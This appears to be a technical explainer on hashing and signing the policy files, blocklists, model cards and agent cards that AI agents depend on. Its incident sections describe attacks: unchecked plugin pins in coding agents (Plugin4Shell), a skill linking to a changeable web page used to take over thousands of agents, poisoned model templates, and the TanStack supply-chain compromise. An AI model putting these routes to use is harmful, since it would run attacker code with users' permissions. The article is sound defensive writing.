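# Cryptographic verification of the safety files that AI agents rely on

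## The files agents rely on and whom they must trust

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions. It uses tools such as a web browser or a payment form, and chooses each step after looking at the result of the last. Many agents load files meant to keep those actions safe. Some set limits on what the agent may do, and others describe how an AI system performed in tests. A *safety artifact* is any file that an agent or its operator consults to decide what is safe. The *provider* is the party that publishes or serves the file, or that runs the AI system it describes. The agent usually trusts the provider's claims that the file is genuine, current and about the right system. Cryptography can check some of these claims, and software companies have used the same tools since the 1990s to protect programs on their way to users.

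A language model turns text into more text, so an agent also needs ordinary software to load the files, call the tools and pass the results back. Engineers call that software the *harness*. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is the harness around the model Claude. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four things that a harness must supply while the agent runs: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way of choosing which text the model sees at each moment; and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying instructions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports a broader sense, in which the harness is everything the model needs and does not itself supply, and finds no single agreed definition.

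Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent to order supplies. The company's security team writes a policy file with spending limits and a list of actions that need a manager's approval. An outside security firm supplies a blocklist of fraudulent shops. The harness loads both files at the start of each session. When an order needs customs forms that the purchasing agent cannot fill in, the agent finds a second agent for hire that can. Before hiring it, the purchasing agent reads its model card and test results, both of which come from the firm that sells it. The company thus relies on four files and wrote only one of them.

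### Four kinds of safety artifact

A *policy file* sets out what an agent may and may not do. Claude Code reads one called managed-settings.json. An administrator writes it, for instance to stop the agent from reading certain files, and either places it on each machine or delivers it through device-management software or Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Managed settings* explains that the harness ranks this file above nearly everything in the developer's own settings. Auditing takes place within Claude Code, where one command shows which source the harness selected and another lists entries that it dropped. If the file is not valid JSON, a common text format for data, Claude Code will not start. This check cannot detect wrong rules in a well-formed file, and a developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the policy.

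Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), a design proposal from May of that year, describes the same weakness in the company's own toolkit for governing agents. The toolkit loads any policy file on disk that parses as valid YAML, another text format for settings, without checking a signature, a hash or the publisher's identity. Anyone who can write to the policy folder can silently change the rules for every agent in the deployment.

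A *blocklist* names the sites or addresses that an agent must avoid. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname, but not the full address, to Anthropic, whose server compares it with a safety blocklist that Anthropic maintains. The harness keeps each answer for five minutes, and a setting turns the check off, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Anthropic writes, serves and interprets this list, while the harness receives answers about single hostnames and never holds the list. An outsider could audit it only by checking one site at a time. Anthropic keeps a second list for the sandbox, a closed-off area for running code, where its app analyses data. That list covers common destinations for moving data out of an organisation, and neither users nor configuration can remove an entry, according to Anthropic's *Network requirements*. The company's purchasing agent would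 be in a slightly better position, since its harness loads the whole list and could at least compare it with someone else's copy.

The other two kinds of file describe an AI system rather than restrict it. A *model card* summarizes a model's abilities and limits, usually with test scores. Developers publish many of them on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where buyers, other developers and automated tools read them. Hugging Face points out that the scores often come from the model's author rather than the wider community. Anyone auditing a card has to rerun the tests, which requires access to the model.

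An *evaluation result* records a single test. On Hugging Face it is a short YAML file in the model's repository, and Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* sets out the format. The file must give the benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the task within it and the score. The date, the test logs and a cryptographic token are optional. Anyone may submit a result for anyone's model. The result then appears on the model's page, where it is labelled "community" until the model's owner accepts it. A "verified" badge requires a valid token, which shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular testing program, so the platform acts as a kind of auditor. Hugging Face still describes the feature as work in progress.

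Agents also publish short descriptions of themselves for one another. In A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, this description is an agent card, which each agent publishes at a fixed path on its own web domain. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google released the protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. The purchasing agent could follow the second agent's card to its model card and test results. The early cards were plain declarations by the agent's owner. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that in an open network, a malicious agent can falsify its abilities on such a card or pose as a reputable service.

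### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. A toy version gives each letter its place in the alphabet, from 1 for *a* to 26 for *z*, and adds up the whole text. If the purchasing agent's policy were the single line "Large orders must wait for approval", its letters would add up to 388. Changing "must" to "may" would lower the sum to 354. The security team can write down 388 when it approves the policy, and anyone who later holds a copy can redo the sum and check whether it still matches.

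Addition makes a poor hash because a forger can write a different message with the same total. "Large orders may wait for one approval" also comes to 388. A usable hash function has to prevent this. *FIPS PUB 180*, the hash function standard from the US standards institute NIST, calls an algorithm secure when no feasible computation can find a message that matches a given hash, or two different messages with the same hash. Any change to the message then gives a different hash with very high probability. Microsoft's proposal uses SHA-256, a function in that standard that always produces 256 bits, usually printed as 64 characters. A blind search for two files with the same SHA-256 hash would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

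A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not who computed it. If the security firm keeps its blocklist and the list's hash on the same server, an intruder who can replace the blocklist can also replace the hash. A hash alone provides what *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) calls integrity, meaning that the content is unaltered, but not authenticity, meaning that it comes from the publisher whose name it carries.

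A *digital signature* provides both. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. The signer uses the private key and the file's hash to compute the signature, which is a number. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but only the holder of the private key can produce one that does.

With small numbers, the arithmetic of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, can be done on a calculator. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 667, and the private key is 411. To sign the policy, the security team raises its hash, 388, to the power of 411 and divides by 667. The remainder, 218, is the signature. To check it, the harness raises 218 to the power of 3, divides by 667 and gets a remainder of 388, which matches the hash of the file it has loaded. If the file has "may" in place of "must", its hash is 354 and the check fails. A forger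 who wants to sign the altered line needs 411, and can work it out by splitting 667 into its prime factors, 23 and 29, which is easy for a number this small. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of about 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in any practical time.

Signatures have two weaknesses even when the arithmetic is sound. First, a signature is never stronger than the hash it signs. The sentence with "one approval" in it would pass the toy check because its hash is also 388. Second, a forger can create a new pair of keys, sign a false policy and supply the new public key with it. The harness must therefore get the right public key from a source it accepts without further proof, which engineers call a *root of trust*.

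### Who does the checking

The harness has to carry out these checks, because the model cannot do so by reading. Whoever wrote the file could have typed "signature valid" at the top, so a model that finds those words in its input has verified nothing. The model can request a check through a tool, but the tool does the computing, and the model's report of the result is again only text. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic draws a similar distinction for testing between an agent's final statement that it has booked a flight and the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. De Macedo's remedy is to run the sensitive steps in ordinary code.

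Claude Code lets users write standing instructions in a text file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic explains that Claude tries to follow these instructions but strict compliance isn't guaranteed, whereas the harness enforces its settings whatever the model decides. If a company used CLAUDE.md to tell its agent to verify the blocklist's signature, the agent might not do it. The harness would enforce the check if the company set it up as a hook, which is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in its work.

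Programmers don't have to write the cryptography themselves. For example, the A2A software kit for Python includes a function that fetches the signer's keys and raises an error if an agent card fails the check, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. How the harness responds is a separate decision, and verifying the file serves no purpose if the harness logs the error and carries on. Microsoft proposes that policy loading should *fail closed*, meaning that if any step of the check fails, the loader applies no part of the policy.

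All of this assumes that the harness can be trusted. The company runs the purchasing agent's harness and can inspect it, but it can't inspect the second agent's harness, which runs on the seller's computers. An outside auditor may not be able to inspect either one.

### The argument and its seven questions

These tools are meant to let an agent or an auditor check a file instead of trusting its provider. *AgentFacts* (2025), which proposes signed descriptions of agents, compares these descriptions to nutrition labels on food and says they will turn an agent's capabilities "from marketing claims into independently validated facts" on which companies could base their purchases. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* more carefully describes the change as a step from trusting the endpoint to verifying the issuer, since a buyer who verifies the issuer still has to rely on it. What a signature proves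 also depends on what the issuer signed. *Beyond DNS* (2025) describes a format, also called AgentFacts, in which signatures cover the capabilities that an agent's owner declares and its performance on them, but third-party audits are optional. A valid signature may therefore cover either an audited score or an owner's unaudited claim.

Whether the argument holds depends on what "checking a file" includes. For the purchasing agent it comes apart into seven questions.

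1. Is the file unchanged? The policy that the harness loads should match, byte for byte, the one that the security team approved. A hash can settle this.
2. Who issued it? A signature ties the blocklist to a key. Something else has to tie the key to the security firm.
3. Does everyone see the same one? The seller could show the purchasing agent one test report and an auditor another, each with a valid signature. Transparency logs, public records that outsiders can watch, exist to expose this.
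4. Is it current? Last month's blocklist still has a valid signature, and it lacks every shop that the firm has added since.
5. Is it about this system? The test report may be accurate for a model that the seller has since swapped for a cheaper one.
6. Was the test run, or the rule applied? A signature on a score does not show that anybody ran the benchmark, and a signature on a policy does not show that a harness enforces it. Some processors can vouch for the code that they run, a technique called remote attestation.
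7. Is the content true? The blocklist may include an honest shop or miss a fraudulent one. The second agent may have earned its score on a test that has little to do with customs forms.

Cryptography helps answer the first six questions, some far more completely than others, but it does not settle the seventh. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, concedes this limit in its format for signed statements about people and things, the *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024): "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." The software company Red Hat reached the same limit while building a system that checks each agent card in two independent ways. One check shows that a trusted build process produced the card, and the other shows that the card belongs to the program now serving it. Red Hat acknowledges in *Who really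 built that?* (2026) that neither check shows that the agent has the skills listed on the card.

*AgentDID* (2026), a design for agent identity that uses the W3C format, includes a sample credential that gives an agent's overall benchmark score as 0.785. The credential also lists four partial scores, links to the full report, and identifies the test dataset by its SHA-256 hash. That hash begins with e3b0c44, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, so it is almost certainly a placeholder. But if an issuer signed the credential as it stands, the signature would be valid, and a harness that checked only the signature would accept a score for an empty test dataset.

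## Checking that a file is unchanged

The first of the seven questions is about *integrity*. A file has integrity if the copy a program is about to use is identical, byte for byte, to the copy that somebody approved. If the approved copy contains a mistake, the program's copy must contain the same mistake to have integrity.

The harness usually has only the hash of the approved copy, H(*A*), and not the copy itself, *A*. To check the copy it is about to load, *B*, it computes H(*B*) and compares the two hashes. If they match, the files are identical, as long as nobody can find two different files with the same hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) calls this property collision resistance.

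Git, the most widely used system for tracking versions of code, identifies each saved version, or *commit*, by a hash. The hash can be used to check that a commit is unchanged, but not who wrote it. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a commit that bears the name of Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel. Anyone can type any name, email address or date into a commit, and this one also had a message that imitated a routine bug fix. Nobody can forge the hash, but it does not prove that the commit belongs in the repository, the project's store of files, where a reader finds it.

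### A check from start to finish

Suppose the security team wants the purchasing agent's harness to load two files, the policy and a copy of the blocklist. The team first hashes each file. Under the toy hash that adds up letters, the policy "Large orders must wait for approval" gives 388, and a blocklist that names a single shop, Bogus Bargains, gives 135. The team then writes a *manifest*, a list of files with their hashes: "policy 388, blocklist 135". It hashes the manifest too, counting numbers at face value, and gets 706. Finally, the team records 706 in the harness's settings, which is called *pinning*. From then on, the harness accepts only a manifest with that hash.

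At the start of each session, the harness hashes the manifest it finds and compares the result with the pin, 706. It then hashes each file and compares the result with the file's entry in the manifest. If an intruder has changed "must" to "may" in the policy, the policy's hash becomes 354 and no longer matches its entry. If the intruder has also changed the entry to 354, the manifest's hash becomes 672 and no longer matches the pin. One short pin can protect thousands of files, as long as the intruder cannot change it too.

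For the check to work, the harness has to fail closed when a hash doesn't match. It also has to refuse any file that isn't in the manifest, because checking only the listed files would miss an extra one. Finally, it has to use the same bytes that it hashed. If it checks the policy on disk and then reopens it to read the rules, the file can change in between, a problem known as a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

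Software developers already use manifests and pins widely. Gan and Ghodsi's system builds on a format called an in-toto Statement, which lists files with their hashes. A second layer wraps the Statement and holds the signature. A Git commit also works as a manifest, since its hash depends on the hashes of all the files in that version. Many programming tools keep a *lockfile*, which records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every outside component a project uses. Microsoft's proposal for signed policies also includes a lockfile.

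Somebody still has to choose the right hash to pin. GitHub, the largest host of Git repositories, runs automated jobs called Actions, and developers are commonly advised to pin their components by commit hash. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), a notice for a webinar in November, reports that attackers exploited gaps in this practice to disguise malicious commits. New lockfiles for these jobs do not resolve provenance, the record of where a component came from. If the pinned commit is malicious, the job will fetch it every time. Pinning also keeps good files from being updated, so a pinned blocklist cannot gain a new shop until someone approves the next version.

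### Same content, different bytes

A hash function processes a file's bytes, not its meaning. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24d. Many text editors add a line break at the end when they save a file, and the hash of "hello" with that line break begins with 5891b5. A person would see no difference on the screen, but a harness that compared the hashes would refuse the file.

Structured text makes the problem worse because programs often rewrite it. These two lines of JSON set the same spending limit:

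`{"limit": 500, "currency": "EUR"}`

`{"currency":"EUR","limit":500}`

A program that loads the first line and saves it again may well produce the second. If the team had hashed the first line, the check would now fail even though no rule has changed.

One solution is a *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing each piece of content. Both sides convert the text to that form before they hash it. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785, 2020) removes the spaces between elements, sorts the names in each object and sets a standard format for numbers. Under these rules, both lines above become the second one, so their hashes match.

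Conversion adds a step that can go wrong. Suppose a policy names the limit twice, first as 500 and then as 50,000. Some programs keep the first value and others the last, so the program that checks the policy and the harness that applies it could end up with different limits. RFC 8785 excludes files with such duplicates, but this only helps if every program follows the rule. It is simpler to hash the raw bytes as they arrive and parse the file only after the check has passed. DSSE, the signature format that wraps an in-toto Statement, takes this approach. Any change of layout, however trivial, then needs a new approval, but this is a minor burden for a policy file that few people edit.

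### Very large files

Hashing a policy file takes less than a thousandth of a second. Hashing a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, takes far longer. The weights matter here because a model card describes one particular set of them. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At four bytes per parameter, 26 seconds works out to about a quarter of a gigabyte per second. At that rate, a 100-gigabyte model would take almost seven minutes. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, also put the time for a model of that size at several minutes. They add that a company may have to verify dozens of model variants a day, which takes hours of computing.

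The delay comes partly from how common hash functions work. SHA-256 cuts a file into blocks and processes them in order, combining each block with the result of the one before, so extra processors do not help. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing every block separately, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the pairing until one hash is left. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, can compute thousands of these hashes at once.

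A tree also reduces the computation needed when part of a file changes. With eight blocks, the full tree takes fifteen hash computations, eight for the blocks and seven for the pairs of hashes above them. If one block changes, only its hash and the three above it need recomputing. For a 100-gigabyte model split into one-megabyte blocks, updating the tree after one block changes takes 18 computations instead of about 200,000. Developers who fine-tune a model (train it further for a special purpose) often change only some of its layers, and Gan and Ghodsi's system can record a separate hash for each layer.

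*Lattice hashing* combines the hashes of a file's blocks by addition. Suppose three blocks have the hashes 41, 87 and 60, and we keep only the last two digits of the sum. The total is 188, so the result is 88. If the second block changes and its new hash is 12, a program can subtract 87 from 88 and add 12 to get 13, without reading the other two blocks. Real lattice hashes use long lists of numbers instead of single numbers, which makes it infeasible to find different blocks with the same total. Since numbers add up to the same total in any order, each block's hash has to be computed from its position as well as its contents. Otherwise someone could rearrange the blocks without changing the result.

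On a GPU, these methods verified models up to 269 times faster, and datasets up to 180 times faster, than Gan and Ghodsi's baseline on an ordinary processor. If the 269-fold speedup applied to the 100-gigabyte model, the seven minutes would fall to about a second and a half. Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, likewise describe signing times falling from minutes to seconds. They also claim that checking takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That is hard to accept for a full check, because they say a GPU reads about one terabyte per second, so reading a gigabyte alone takes a millisecond. The figure is more plausible for a recheck that skips the unchanged parts of a tree.

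Besides being faster, hashing the weights on the GPU, where the model will run, closes a gap between check and use. If an ordinary processor checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, they could change during the transfer. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's own system is secure, and in Spoczynski and Melara's design the hardware protection for the check depends on future Intel technology. Faster hashing also doesn't help to check a compressed, or *quantized*, copy of a model against the original, because the copy has different bytes and therefore a different hash.

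### Three ways to miss a change

Spack is a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software components. When it downloaded an archive, it computed the archive's SHA-256 hash and compared it with the recorded one. For Git repositories, a Spack developer hoped to rely on the pinned commit's hash instead. In *Commit SHA1 == SHA1 checksum?*, a message to Git's mailing list, the developer asked whether Git guarantees that the files it delivers match that hash and, if so, when and where.

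AI coding agents install *plugins*, packages of instructions and code, from catalogues called marketplaces. A marketplace can review a plugin at one commit and pin that commit so that users get only the reviewed code. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on September 17, 2026, describes a flaw in how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI handled these pins. Each agent requested the pinned commit but never checked that it had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, which would run with all the permissions of the employee using the agent. The agent would still report a clean installation at the pinned commit.

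In Plugin4Shell, the harness had the right hash on record but did not compare it with the hash of what arrived. The flaw did not depend on breaking a hash function, although Git's traditional function, SHA-1, has a known weakness, and researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. According to Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, the repair takes one line of code that compares what arrived with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR points out that marketplaces cannot fully make the repair themselves, because the agent resolves the pin on the user's machine.

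AIR sells its own marketplace, which it says is unaffected, so it has an interest in the story, but its main finding has some outside support. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages and found a line about verifying plugin hashes in the notes for Codex 0.146.0. Anthropic confirmed to AIR in June that it had fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, but the notes for that release do not mention the fix. Google told AIR in August that it would not repair Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. Constantin reported that Microsoft had not shipped a fix for Copilot by September 21, and Digital Matters found no sign of one in Copilot's public notes six days later. GitHub's documentation described a pinned installation as immune to later changes in the repository. An auditor who relied on that documentation, or on Claude Code's release notes, would not have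 learned that the pins had not been checked.

A harness can also make the comparison correctly and still miss a change outside the file. A *skill* is a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In a test in June 2026, AIR published a skill that pointed to a web page, which could change after reviewers had approved the skill. By its own count, AIR gained control of more than 26,000 agents. A pin on the skill would have matched throughout, because the hash covers the page's address but not its contents. The purchasing agent would have the same problem if its policy read "follow the approval rules on the finance department's page". The W3C's credential format has an optional field for the hash of a linked file, which extends the check to that file. This works for a test report that should never change, but a page that people update regularly would fail the check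 after every edit.

AIR also reports that repository takeovers affected 925 skills in use on 134,000 agents. In those cases the skill itself can change, so a pin would help if the harness checks the skill against it.

The third gap arises when the manifest omits some of the model's files. A language model usually comes with templates, which add text around a user's question before the model receives it, and metadata files, which hold its settings. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) observe in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that developers routinely verify a model's weights but often leave these smaller files unprotected. In their tests on fifteen models, changes to the smaller files altered what users saw but not the weights, so a signature over the weights would have remained valid in every case. A statement that a model is signed is therefore incomplete unless it lists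 the files the signature covers.

### Committing to a file before showing it

A hash can also fix the content of a file before anyone else sees it. The author publishes the hash first and the file later, and readers then hash the file and check that the result matches. Cryptographers call the published hash a *commitment*. It should be *binding*, which means the author cannot later produce a different file with the same hash, and collision resistance ensures this. The commitment should also be *hiding*, which means nobody can work out the file's content from the hash.

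A hash alone does not always hide the message. Suppose the firm that sells the second agent commits to a test score, a whole number from 0 to 100, by publishing the score's hash. A competitor can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to put a long random number *r* in front of the message *m* and publish H(*r*, *m*). To open the commitment, the seller reveals both *r* and *m*. If *r* has 128 bits, the competitor would have to try up to 2<sup>128</sup> values of *r* for each score. A long report in free wording is hard to guess even without *r*, but a short one on a standard form might not be.

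Commitments are useful in software security. Someone who finds a serious flaw normally tells the software's maintainers in private and waits for a repair, since publishing the details at once would help attackers. In the meantime, the finder has no public proof of the discovery. Anthropic faced this problem on a large scale in April 2026, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic (2026) stated that the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical account published the same day, includes hashes in place of details that the company could not yet reveal. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), these included commitments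 to further flaws in the FreeBSD operating system, made with SHA-3, a newer hash standard than SHA-256.

When Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the hashes published earlier. A match shows that the same text existed when the hash was published. If Anthropic later exaggerated a flaw, or added a discovery that someone else had since published, the hash would not match. The hash alone does not prove its own date, because Anthropic controls its own website and could in principle replace a hash there. Copies of the hashes that outsiders saved in April would expose a replacement.

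Until a report is published, its hash proves very little. The hash doesn't reveal what the file contains, so outsiders can't tell whether the reported flaw is real, how serious it is or whether it was already known. The number of hashes is also weak evidence of the number of flaws, since two versions of one report have different hashes. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them, and the hashes of unpublished reports can't help settle that question.

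Once a commitment is opened, other researchers can try to reproduce the flaw in the affected version of the software. Anthropic also claims that the model found the flaw without human help, but opening the commitment does not show this. A commitment also does not oblige its author to open it. If some of the hashes stay unopened for years, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the flaw is still waiting to be repaired or the report was wrong.

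## Checking who signed a file and how it was built

The second of the seven questions is who issued a file, and a full answer covers both who signed it and how it was built. *Authenticity* means that the signature really comes from the claimed signer, which for the purchasing agent's blocklist is the security firm. *Provenance* is how the file was built. A provenance record for the blocklist would list its source files, the program that assembled them and the computer system that ran the program.

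A file can have a valid signature even if someone tampered with the process that built it. In 2020 SolarWinds, which sells network-management software, sent its customers an update with a hidden back door. Intruders had entered the company's build system, the machines that turn source code into a finished program, and inserted their own code. SolarWinds signed the update without noticing, so customers who checked the signature could confirm that the update came from SolarWinds but could not detect the added code.

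### The burden of long-lived keys

Kalu and Davis trace software signing back to June 1996, when Microsoft announced signatures for programs that people download from the web. Most developers now get their components from *registries*, central collections such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Registries have tightened their own security with stricter logins and audit records, and some people ask whether signatures are still worth the trouble. Kalu and Davis answer that a registry's protections do not cover a file after it leaves the registry. If the company keeps a copy of the blocklist on its own server, or carries it by hand into a network with no internet connection, a signature can show that the copy is still genuine, but the registry cannot.

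Private keys are hard to look after. If someone steals the key, every file signed with it becomes suspect. If the team loses it, releases stop. Replacing a key also takes a lot of work, since every user needs to get the new public key from a source they trust. Red Hat observes that most teams therefore do not sign their files. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, argues against long-lived keys for the same reasons. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) cites SolarWinds as an example of a leaked key, but it is a poor example because the intruders did not need the key.

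### Signing with a login

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, does away with the long-lived key. It ties each signature to a login that the signer already has, such as a company account or the identity that GitHub gives to an automated job. Suppose the security firm publishes its blocklist through such a job:

1. The job asks GitHub for a *token*, a short-lived signed message that identifies the repository and the job.
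2. The job creates a new pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a *certificate*, a signed statement that this public key belongs to this job. The certificate expires within minutes.
3. The job signs the blocklist's hash with the private key.
4. The job records the signature and the certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and gets back proof of the entry.
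5. The job deletes the private key.

With toy numbers, suppose the new public key is the pair (3, 391) and the certificate is valid from 10:00 to 10:10. The blocklist's hash is 135, as before, and the signature is 356. The log entry is timestamped 10:02.

Three months later, the harness loads the blocklist. It raises 356 to the power of 3, divides by 391 and gets a remainder of 135, which matches the file. It checks the certificate against Fulcio's public key, which it holds as a root of trust. The certificate expired long ago, but the log entry shows that the job signed the file while the certificate was still valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* stresses that verification keeps working after the certificate expires.

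Finally, the harness must compare the identity in the certificate with one that the company recorded in advance, here the release job in the security firm's repository. Anyone with a suitable account can get a certificate from Fulcio, so a forger could sign a false blocklist under their own name and pass every other check. Sigstore's command for verifying a model therefore takes the expected identity and the login provider as inputs.

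With Sigstore, the private key is no longer stored on a disk where a thief could steal it, but the harness has to trust GitHub's login system, Fulcio and the log. A thief who takes over the firm's account can sign as the firm. If a rogue insider releases models in a company's name, the log makes the release visible to anyone who looks for it. It does not prevent the release, although Sigstore argues that it does.

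### Recording how a file was made

A signature over the blocklist alone doesn't show how the firm produced it. The in-toto Statement, the format that lists files with their hashes, can also record this. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, describes the Statement's parts. The *subject* is the list of files and hashes, the *predicate type* is the kind of claim, and the *predicate* is the claim itself. For the blocklist, the subject would be "blocklist, 135", the predicate type "build provenance", and the predicate something like "the release job built this from commit 4f2a in the firm's repository". The signature covers all three parts, so nobody can move the claim to another file without invalidating the signature.

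The same format can hold a test score or the result of a security scan. A signed statement of this kind is called an *attestation*. The signature does not make the claim true, and Kainan and Hershman add that it does not show that the claim includes every relevant fact.

The reliability of a provenance record depends on the system that wrote it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open-source standard that grades build systems. At level 2, the build runs on a hosted service instead of a developer's laptop, and the service signs the provenance. This stops an impostor who uploads a fake package under a familiar name, because they cannot get provenance that points to the real project's repository.

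Level 3 adds isolation. A build must not be able to access the platform's secrets, including the key that signs the provenance. It also must not be able to plant false entries in a cache (a store of reusable files) that another build uses, or leave behind anything that affects a later build. According to SLSA, this shifts the user's trust from every developer who can influence the build, as at level 2, to the platform. On GitHub, developers currently reach level 3 by calling a shared build procedure instead of writing their own, so users must still trust whoever controls that procedure.

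### Models and agent cards

AI models, like other software, need signatures because the team that deploys a model is usually not the one that trained it, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Nothing on a public hub shows that an uploaded model matches what came out of training. Model Signing v1.0, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in April 2025, signs models of any size and format. Developers from Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work.

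Two months later the group published the signature format as a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file by its hash, with one signature over the whole manifest. The manifest can include settings files and datasets as well as weights, so a developer who lists them all closes the gap that Arif and colleagues found. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Signers can use Sigstore, a company's own certificates or a plain key pair.

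CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication, and a signature made at publication would cover the altered model. Sigstore's developers hope to build signing into the command that saves a model, so that nobody has to remember to do it. CoSAI also wants users to verify the files after downloading them and again just before loading them into memory.

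CoSAI sorts signers' claims about a model into three kinds. An integrity claim gives the model's hash, a provenance claim describes how the model was made, and a property claim can be anything else, such as a test score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A user who trusts A checks the signature and, if it is valid, believes the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the user trusts A less in future. This gives A a reason to be honest only if someone is likely to discover a false claim. Anyone who compares a false hash with the file will notice the mismatch, but a false test score can go unnoticed until someone repeats the test.

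CoSAI also describes three stages of adoption. A company starts by signing its models as they are. It then links each model to the ones it was derived from, and finally publishes structured records that other companies can check automatically against their own rules. An OMS signature by itself belongs to the first stage. Every model that NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has one. CoSAI expects such signatures to bring many benefits, including immunity for producers against claims of negligence. The immunity seems doubtful, since a signature also ties a faulty model to the company that released it.

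Agent cards, like models, can be tampered with between the developer and the user. Red Hat describes how a card passes from a build job into storage and then to the program that shows it to other agents. Someone who broke into the storage could swap the card, and a check on the running agent would not detect the swap. In Red Hat's August 2026 design, the build job signs the card through Sigstore and adds details of the repository, commit and build procedure. Before the card becomes active, the software that manages the agents verifies the signature, the signer's identity and the log entry. It first converts the card to the canonical form in RFC 8785, so that layout changes don't invalidate the signature.

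Companies can first run the check in a mode that only records failures. Once they turn enforcement on, the software refuses cards with bad signatures but still accepts unsigned cards. Red Hat allows unsigned cards so that teams can switch over gradually. Until a company removes this exception, the check cannot detect when someone replaces a signed card with an unsigned one. Red Hat presents the work as a development project, not as a supported product.

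A directory of agents can use the same tools. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello, Pandey and Polic, 2025) describes a design from the network company Cisco that uses the SHA-256 hash of each agent's record as the record's address. Signatures are separate files that point to that address, so several parties can sign one record without changing it. The purchasing agent's company could then require signatures from both the seller and an auditor on the second agent's record.

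Signing is optional in this directory too, and each user decides what to accept. The paper's example is a search for agents tagged "eval.safety.v1-pass". If only the seller signed the record, the tag is the seller's own claim. Muscariello and colleagues let users set rules about who must have signed, and a cautious user would need such a rule before relying on the tag.

### From "validly signed" to "safe"

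It is tempting to conclude that a validly signed file is safe. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The signature is valid and belongs to the expected signer.
2. The provenance record is accurate.
3. The build ran only what the developers meant it to run.
4. What the developers meant to publish is harmless.

In an attack in May 2026, some of these premises held and others failed. The target was TanStack, a group of free software libraries for building websites, one of which has more than 12 million downloads a week. On May 11, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious package files across 42 TanStack packages on npm, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. The security company Socket suspected that the added code stole passwords and keys. The attack was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which spread to more than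 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models.

The signatures on the malicious packages were valid because the attacker had obtained the login token of TanStack's release job and used it to get a genuine Sigstore certificate. A user who compared the signer with the expected identity would have found the right repository, release job and branch. The provenance was also accurate, since it recorded the system and job that had produced the packages.

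The third premise was false. TanStack had a job that ran outside contributors' code with the main repository's privileges. That job shared a cache with the release job, so altered files could pass into the release job, and code running there could read its login token. TanStack stated that nobody had stolen any npm tokens or compromised its publishing procedure, which may be true, but the attacker did not need to do either.

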